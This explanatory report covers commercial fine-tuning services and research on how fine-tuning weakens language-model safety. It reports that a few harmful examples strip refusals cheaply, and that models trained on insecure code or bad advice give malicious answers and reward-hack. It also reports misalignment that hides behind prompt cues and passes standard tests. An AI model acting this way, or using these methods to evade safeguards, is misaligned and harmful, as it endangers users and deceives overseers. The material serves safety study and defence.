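Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and still offers fine-tuning for some of them. Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to "gated" general availability in May, the same month that OpenAI began closing its own service. Customers must request access through Microsoft's model catalogue and wait for approval. Approved customers receive the service guarantees that companies usually want before relying on a product.

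Microsoft also keeps older tuned models running longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, the company promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned versions until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run on Foundry for a year after Microsoft ends training for that model.

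However, customers can't move a tuned model from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft advised OpenAI customers to bring their training data and run the job again. But for GPT-4o, Microsoft stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers after March 31, 2026, more than a month before OpenAI told its customers about the closure.

### Gemini on Google Cloud

Accounts conflict on whether customers can fine-tune Gemini, because Google has two APIs and changed its policy during 2026. In May 2025, Google retired the last tunable model in the Gemini API for developers, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* directed customers to Vertex AI, the cloud service that Google has since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

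Even there, customers could not tune Gemini 3 at first. In June 2026, a developer asked Google in *Allowlist request* for special access to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because the tuning menu showed only Gemini 2.5 models.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google began limited supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on May 20, 2026, and opened a public preview on June 22 that also covered Gemini 3.5 Flash. It made the service generally available on October 19 and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Reinforcement fine-tuning has been in preview since June 15. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the models that support it.

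All the tunable Gemini 3 models belong to the faster, cheaper Flash lines. Google released four Gemini 4 models in October and November, and none of their release notes mentions tuning. Google may add tuning later, as it did for Gemini 3.

### The end of Claude fine-tuning

Customers could once fine-tune one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest in its family. In July 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic launches fine-tuning service and new prompt tuner* described a preview that ran only in Amazon's Oregon data centres and accepted only text. When the service left preview that November, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

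According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku entered the "Legacy" stage in Oregon on March 10, 2026, and customers can't start new tuning jobs on a Legacy model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was out of date in July 2026 and still listed Haiku as tunable there. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives September 10 as the date the model stopped working in Oregon and most other regions, with the rest due to follow in November.

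Anthropic has not ruled out offering fine-tuning again. Its *Service Specific Terms* state that the company "may offer" fine-tuning, without naming a model. For now, a business that wants a customised Claude has to rely on prompts.

### Amazon's Nova and open-weight models

Amazon is more permissive with its own Nova models. On Bedrock, customers can tune Nova 2 Lite with supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning. SageMaker AI gives engineers more control. According to AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*, they can use LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model, or retrain all of the weights.

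Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, lets customers start from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, rather than a finished model. They can then mix their own data with Amazon's. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) says this helps a model learn a company's specialist knowledge without forgetting its general skills. Customers need a subscription that Amazon must approve, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*.

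Even these customers don't get the weights. According to WorkOS, a software company that reviewed the service, Forge models run only on Bedrock. A company can therefore pay for a large part of a model's training and still depend on Amazon to run it.

Open-weight models give customers more freedom. In March 2026, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced tuning for models including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3.2. A month earlier, AWS (2026) had extended Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models through an interface that works like OpenAI's. Developers leaving OpenAI's service can therefore reuse some of their code and still tune an OpenAI model, though not one of the company's strongest.

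Tinker, launched in October 2025, lets customers choose the training method. They write the training program on an ordinary computer, and Tinker runs the heavy calculations on its own machines. Customers can then download the trained LoRA weights and run the model through another provider.

### What developers gain

Fine-tuning is most useful when a company has one narrow job to do many times. Suppose a retailer wants to sort a million customer emails into 40 categories. A large general model might do this well, but a small model fine-tuned on several thousand sorted emails could do it equally well, faster and at lower cost.

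AWS's SageMaker page describes how the energy company Exowatt fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 86,000 rows of data to analyse energy markets. AWS reports results on 2,000 answers kept out of the training data, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Qwen scored 0.415 before training and afterwards beat both Claude models in the comparison.

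Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion weights, which take up roughly 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it can run on a single data-centre chip. The result doesn't mean the tuned model was better than Claude at anything else, and it depended on a large set of training examples, which many companies don't have.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can help a company that has fewer examples but can check answers automatically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) reported that the method raised accuracy by an average of 66% over the base models. If that is a relative gain, as seems likely, a model that was right 45% of the time would rise to about 75%. The gain may vary widely between tasks, and a model that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

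Training can be cheap. AWS News Feed's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) describes how AWS tuned a Nova model on ATIS, a collection of airline travel questions, in an hour and a half for $2.18. Using the tuned model cost the same as using the original. Preparing and checking the data would probably cost a company far more than the training.

Some providers charge more for each request to a tuned model. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base price, so tuning saves money only if it cuts the cost of each request by more than a third before the surcharge. Tuning can do this by shortening prompts. If a prompt contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and a 200-token email, and tuning makes 1,800 of the instruction tokens unnecessary, the input falls from 2,200 tokens to 400. At 1.5 times the price, those 400 tokens cost as much as 600 at the base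 price, which cuts the input cost by 73%. Discounts for repeated prompts would make the saving smaller.

A tuned model may also need less reasoning. Google Cloud recommends turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting for supervised tuning, because the model learns to directly produce the kind of answer in its training data. The developer who asked for access to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had already tried everything possible with prompts, and was building a live interview tool in which long prompts and long reasoning would both cause delays.

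### What prompting and retrieval can replace

Google Cloud told developers in April 2026 that good prompts with examples would be enough in many cases, without fine-tuning. It recommended tuning when a company needs answers to follow its style guide more consistently or to always use an unusual data format. For common formats, many APIs offer structured outputs, a setting that forces the answer to fit a template the customer supplies.

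Retrieval is usually better than fine-tuning for facts that change. The customer's software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. If a hotel changes its cancellation policy, it only has to update one document. A model fine-tuned on the old policy could keep repeating it until the hotel retrained the model. Retrieval also lets staff see which document an answer came from.

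Prompting and retrieval don't change the model itself. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* argues that they supply context without giving a model "native understanding" of a business. AWS has an interest in selling training, but its argument holds for some jobs. For example, an experienced insurance assessor may judge thousands of claims correctly without being able to write down every rule, but a model can learn from those decisions through fine-tuning.

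Microsoft (2026) advised customers to first test the original model on 10 to 100 examples, using the best prompt they can write, and to fine-tune it only if it still falls short. It recommended reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with clear right answers, such as choosing the correct software tool or extracting data from a form. For tone and style, it recommended prompts or supervised fine-tuning.

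Unlike prompting, reinforcement fine-tuning can also teach a model to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a grader checks only that a customer-service model fills in a refund form correctly, the model may learn to issue refunds without looking up the order, which would raise its score but make the service worse. Microsoft recommends giving credit for the necessary intermediate steps and testing the model on real cases it has not trained on.

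### When the base model retires

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API owns the training data but can't download the tuned model. When the provider retires the base model, the customer has to repeat the training on a new one, if the provider offers one for fine-tuning. The old training settings may not suit the new model, and fine-tuning may no longer be worth paying for if the new model already does the job well. The customer has to test everything again before switching.

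In April 2026, a Google customer described this problem in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer was using tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17 but had not yet made any Gemini 3 model tunable. It opened a public preview of tuning that included Gemini 3.5 Flash on June 22, five days after the planned shutdown. Google has not included a Pro model from the Gemini 3 family in its tuning announcements since, so a customer who wanted to keep a tuned Gemini had to move to a smaller line.

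Customers can face restrictions on a Bedrock model well before it shuts down. Once the model enters the Legacy stage, they can't train an improved version or buy new reserved capacity for an existing one. They may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days, and the developer can raise the price after three months. These rules give customers time to leave but make a tuned model harder to maintain in the meantime.

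Customers who rely on one cloud service still have this problem with an open-weight model. On September 30, 2026, Amazon moved 26 open-weight models on Bedrock to Legacy status. That change and earlier retirements ended new tuning jobs for every Llama model on Bedrock's July list. But a customer who has the tuned weights can run them on another service or on its own hardware, and someone tuning Llama elsewhere can download the same base model and train it again.

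Customers of closed models can prepare for a shutdown by keeping their training data, graders and test questions in a form that works with several providers. They can then compare a tuned open-weight model with a newer closed one before they have to choose. This takes extra work, but customers who were tuning GPT-4.1 in October 2026 had only three months to do it.

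## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in three ways, which people often conflate when they argue about fine-tuning APIs. Someone can deliberately train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. An honest customer can accidentally weaken those refusals by training on ordinary data. Training on bad answers in one narrow subject can also make a model behave maliciously in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

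### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through the company's API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

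| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
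| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning it on ten other examples, none openly harmful and none flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool, raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. The starting rates differ between datasets because each dataset had its own system prompt.

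The results for harmless data surprised people more. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from about 18. It was still much safer than the deliberately damaged versions, but a customer who only wanted a more useful chatbot would have had no reason to expect the change.

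Fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals in both models. Larger changes to the weights at each step and smaller batches of examples generally did more harm to Llama's safety training.

### Harmless data and newer models

Later results for fine-tuning on harmless data are less alarming, though inconsistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which such fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

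More recently, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark called EMERGE on eight open-weight models, including Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They were mainly studying bad training data, but for 12 of their 13 datasets they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour on tests that included requests for dangerous content. Newer models may retain their safety training better, but gentler training could also explain the difference from Qi and colleagues' results, because EMERGE used LoRA and small training steps, while Qi and colleagues retrained all of Llama's weights.

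OpenAI's researchers had a less reassuring result with GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model became mildly incoherent and mildly misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless data written by people. The choice of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. A customer therefore can't use an average over many datasets to predict what will happen with their own.

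### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so an answer that begins "I cannot" is likely to continue as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly teaches a model to produce such openings.

Researchers tested a version of Llama 2 with no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training on ordinary text had already made the model likely to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore produce refusals by changing only how answers begin.

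To find out whether it does, they took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the safety-trained model with those of the original at each token. The measure they used, called KL divergence, is

Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the original model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the safety-trained model gives a refusing first word a 98% chance and a helpful one 2%, while the original gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then about 1.5. If both models give the same probabilities for the fiftieth word, it is zero there. In the real models, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

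Companies' training methods help explain this. People who write example refusals don't normally start by helping and then refuse, so the model gets little training in stopping partway through a harmful answer. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that training would correct.

If refusals depend on a few opening words, a small amount of training can remove the refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Restricting how much fine-tuning could change those tokens made the refusals more durable, which further supports the explanation.

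Harmless data could have the same effect to a lesser degree, because a model trained on thousands of answers that open helpfully may become more likely to open that way in general. However, the main experiments used models with about seven billion weights that do not reason at length before answering. A reasoning model may reason about whether to refuse long before it starts its answer, so the explanation may not fully apply to current systems.

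### Forgetting what the new data does not exercise

Another explanation is that fine-tuning can weaken any skill the new data doesn't cover, including refusing. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only to predict the answers in the new dataset. If the dataset is about invoices, an update that improves the model's invoices can also make it less likely to refuse to help with fraud, without increasing the training loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes the loss of safety from harmless data as an example of it. Adding examples of refusals to the training data can help, but too many make the model reject harmless questions.

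*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training a model on invoices can at first leave the weights that matter for safety mostly unchanged. Later it alters them, according to the paper, because the path that training follows through the possible weights curves towards the ones that safety depends on. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. Real training doesn't always follow that pattern. In the 2023 experiments, more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, possibly because the models became worse at answering anything.

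Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals without making the model forget which requests are harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the model's activations can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals have weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also treats the problem as a broken connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. If that is right, repairing a tuned model should be easier than teaching it safety from scratch.

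These explanations are compatible, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more, including models' tendency to drift back towards what they learned before safety training.

### Training on insecure code

Losing refusals makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In February 2025, researchers reported a different effect, in which a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to harmless requests. The work later appeared in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

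Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained of boredom, the model gave dangerous advice about old medicines.

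Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. By this measure, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

The 20% figure overstates how often this would happen on an arbitrary question. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's group picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still far from zero for a model fine-tuned only on code.

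### What the control models rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none developed similar behaviour. This rules out several more mundane explanations for the result.

One control model, fine-tuned on secure code, did not start praising Nazis as the model fine-tuned on insecure code did. This suggests that neither fine-tuning in general nor training only on code caused the behavior.

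A model trained to comply with harmful requests, as in the 2023 experiments, did so but didn't volunteer malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer such answers, but it usually still refused openly harmful requests. A provider that tested a tuned model only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment, and one that tested only for malicious opinions could miss a model that complies with harmful requests.

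The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model still learned to write insecure code but stayed well behaved on other tasks, so bad code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code looks like deception, and the model generalises from that.

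The effect also appeared in a model that had no safety or instruction training, so it isn't just a side effect of how companies teach models to behave. The closer a question's format was to that of the training data, the more often the model gave a misaligned answer.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internals to study the cause. They first showed that code wasn't the only training data that could produce broad misalignment. Incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also produced it, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, and it listed robbing a bank first.

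The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and people can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most. From 2.1 million features, the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then artificially strengthened each one to test its effect. Ten had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

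The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

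Wang and colleagues concluded that a model learns many kinds of character, including villains, from the text used early in its training. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes those answers more probable, and the model also adopts the rest of the character's behaviour. Experiments with the reasoning model o3-mini fit this account. The model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers, with no examples to copy, and misalignment still spread to other subjects. Some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona".

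Training can also weaken features that help keep a model aligned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that restoring certain ones realigns the models. For many of these features, suppressing them in the original model caused only limited misalignment.

### How much training reverses it

The misaligned GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to 0%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score down to 0.5% in a similar number of steps.

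The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. In a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that some bad behaviours remained above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Training on another subject seems to have suppressed the spread of the behaviour without undoing what the model had learned.

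*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It tested three common remedies for misalignment, including further training on examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The models then passed the standard tests, but when a prompt contained certain cues, they showed the same broad misalignment as models that had received no remedy. The remedies lowered the overall rate of misalignment, but a company relying on the standard tests could believe it had fixed a model that still misbehaved in some conversations. The study also found that such cues can be hard to predict.

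A fast recovery can also be an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again in the second round. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but it shows that an unrelated difference between datasets can easily be mistaken for a change in values.

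### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, after they were trained on insecure code.

Emergent misalignment is often weak or absent in smaller open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models twice each and found clear misalignment in both runs for only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

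Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the problem comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, after watching the coding skill and the misalignment develop in one 32-billion-weight model. Unlike them, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, so a model with a small amount of misalignment could pass.

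Domingues and colleagues replaced the handful of questions with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the model used up. A model that went from 10% to 28% would score 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

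Average scores across the 13 datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models in the test. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen's score may be near zero because the model has an unusual design, and the LoRA training did not reach some of the parts that combine information from different words.

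Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, this group found no clear link with size. But its largest model had 70 billion weights, so the group could not have detected an effect that appears only above 200 billion.

A low average can hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 on deception, although it changed little on most other behaviours. If it had deceived in 60% of the test cases before training, that score would mean about 77% afterwards. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, despite a measurable rise in discrimination. Some of the studies that found no effect may have used too few questions.

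### The dispute over personas

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features much like OpenAI's in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate down almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

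Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The less similar a question was, the less malicious the tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

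They also tested whether one internal "misalignment direction" explains every case. They found such a direction in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

Both sides could be partly right. Strengthening a persona feature does cause misaligned answers, and a correlation between misalignment and distance from the training data doesn't disprove that. But Li and colleagues' results count against a wholesale change of character, which should make a model about equally malicious on every subject. Fine-tuning may strengthen persona features most on questions that resemble the training data. Similarity to the training data could therefore help a provider choose which questions to test.

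### The evidence on current frontier models

The closed models in these studies are several generations old. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) used GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model available for fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Microsoft's approved customers could run them on GPT-5, and Google Cloud customers could use the Flash models, if the companies' terms and data checks allowed it.

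The evidence is strongest for deliberate removal of safety training. It worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, and it also worked on GPT-4o when Betley's group trained a control model to comply with harmful requests. Nothing in the proposed mechanisms suggests that a newer model would be immune, since fine-tuning can change whatever safety training put into the weights. The 2023 success rates don't show whether an attacker could get such a training job past a provider's checks today.

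The least certain question is how much fine-tuning weakens safety training by accident. The large effects were found in models released in 2023, and the newest open-weight models barely changed when Domingues and colleagues trained them on good answers. Current closed models might do as well or better, but their safety training and their customers' datasets are different. Providers could test this by fine-tuning their models on typical business data, and publish the refusal rates before and after.

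Several groups have found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so it is well established in those models. It is unclear whether newer models are more or less vulnerable. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, which suggested that more capable models might be more vulnerable, but the newest open-weight models in the EMERGE benchmark changed least.

It also seems unlikely to affect many honest customers. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-4o, misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the answers in a health dataset were wrong, or at least 75% of the code in a coding dataset was insecure. Few businesses would knowingly train on data that bad. A smaller share of bad answers might still not be entirely safe, because the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

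## Can a provider offer fine-tuning safely?

A provider can make fine-tuning much safer than it was in the 2023 experiments, but no published defence is good enough to rely on alone. Providers can intervene when a customer applies, when the training data arrives, during training, before the tuned model is deployed, and whenever it receives a request. The table shows what three companies describe in their documentation, mainly OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* and Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

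| Stage | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the customer | Existing fine-tuning customers only | Approval needed for GPT-5 | Open to Google Cloud customers |
| Screening the data | No check described | Rejects data with too much violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm | No check described |
| Constraining the training | No safety constraint described | No safety constraint described | No safety constraint described |
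| Testing the tuned model | 13 safety categories | The same four subjects as for the data | Optional quality tests, which the customer sets up |
| Checking its traffic | Abuse logs, kept for 30 days by default | Real-time filters and abuse monitoring | No check described in the tuning guides |

The gaps don't prove that a company does nothing at that stage, since it may be keeping a check secret from attackers, but outsiders can't judge a safeguard they don't know about.

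### Before training starts

Identity checks work for fine-tuning as they do for other kinds of access, and a provider can make them more thorough because there are far fewer training jobs than API requests. OpenAI counted hundreds of thousands of tuned models, from thousands of organisations, after it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023. A person could read an application for each job and ask what the model is for. But vetting doesn't prevent an honest customer from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

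Next, the provider can screen the training data. If Microsoft's automatic check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. The four categories don't include malware or fraud, two subjects on which refusals weakened most in the 2023 experiments. Microsoft may have added categories since, because its page may be out of date. It still describes GPT-4o as one of the company's most advanced tunable models.

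A filter that looks for harmful text can miss examples that look harmless but weaken safety training. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, instead estimated what each example would do to the model. They calculated how training on it would shift the weights, and whether that shift would make the model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request. Apart from a constant, the harm score is

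−Δθ · ∇S,

where Δθ is the shift in the weights and ∇S shows how the safety score S responds to a small change in each weight. Take a model with only two weights. Suppose an example would change them by −0.02 and +0.01, and S rises by 5 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second. Safety would change by (−0.02 × 5) + (0.01 × −2) = −0.12, so the example gets a harm score of 0.12. To calculate S, the researchers compared how strongly the model favoured "I", as in "I can't", over "Sure" as the first word of its answer.

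Hu and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data for tasks such as summarising conversations. With their filter, fewer than 6% of harmful requests succeeded against the tuned models, which remained about as useful. The provider first tunes the model on all the data and tests it, then filters the data only if the model fails. Scoring the examples takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the data, and the provider then has to train again, so a job that normally takes three passes would take about seven.

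The method depends on the safety test that decides whether to filter. Hu and colleagues assumed this test was reliable and excluded attacks designed to get past it.

Research has shown that a determined customer can defeat data screening when it is the only defence. Providers therefore have to rely more on safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers and account monitoring, which the customer's training can't change.

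### Constraining the training

Because the provider runs the training, it can also control how the model learns. It can mix examples of refusals into the customer's data and limit which weights change or how much they change.

Freezing the weights that matter most for safety may not be enough, because safety can depend on a combination of weights. Suppose a model refuses properly only while two weights, currently 3 and 1, add up to 4. Freezing the first doesn't help if training changes the second to 2. A better approach is to describe the pair by its sum and difference, then freeze the sum. Training can still change the weights, but only to pairs that add up to 4, such as 2.5 and 1.5.

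*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole matrices. Its method, WSR-Tune, records a model's activations on harmful requests paired with refusals and finds the main directions in which they vary. It rewrites each weight matrix in terms of these directions, freezes the 10% of the new values that most affect refusals, and trains the rest on the customer's data. The researchers tested the method on a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, using plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

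| Training method | Share of values frozen | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 53.84% |
| Freezing original weights | 10% | 33.95% |
| Freezing original weights | 30% | 21.44% |
| Freezing original weights | 50% | 18.43% |
| WSR-Tune | 10% | 14.67% |

WSR-Tune protected the model better than freezing half of its weights did, and left far more of the model free to learn the customer's task. Kim and colleagues also report a better balance between safety and task performance than earlier methods. Still, about one attack in seven worked, and Llama 2 is an old, small model. The result is most relevant to honest customers, because the method is meant to preserve safety during ordinary fine-tuning, not to withstand someone trying to remove it.

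Keeping the first few words of answers close to the original model's is one way to protect refusals, but it struggles against deliberately harmful data, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some earlier defences had collapsed by the fifth training pass through a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, while its own method held for 50. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) also used longer training to test defences under sustained exposure to harmful examples. A provider could cap the number of passes, but would have to apply the cap across all of a customer's jobs on the same model.

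Providers can also harden a model before any customer trains it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tests one such method that doesn't require access to the customer's data, which would suit customers with confidential records. The study separately measures whether the tuned model still refuses and whether its answers are harmful, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give an answer that is useless to an attacker.

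Hardening a model can make it worse at the tasks customers later train it for. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes this effect with Vaccine, a well-known method that simulates the disturbance harmful training would cause and teaches the model to withstand it. Combining methods may help. The survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle found that Vaccine and a defence applied during tuning complemented each other. *Antibody* (2026) also combines two steps, hardening the model first and then giving suspected harmful examples less influence during training.

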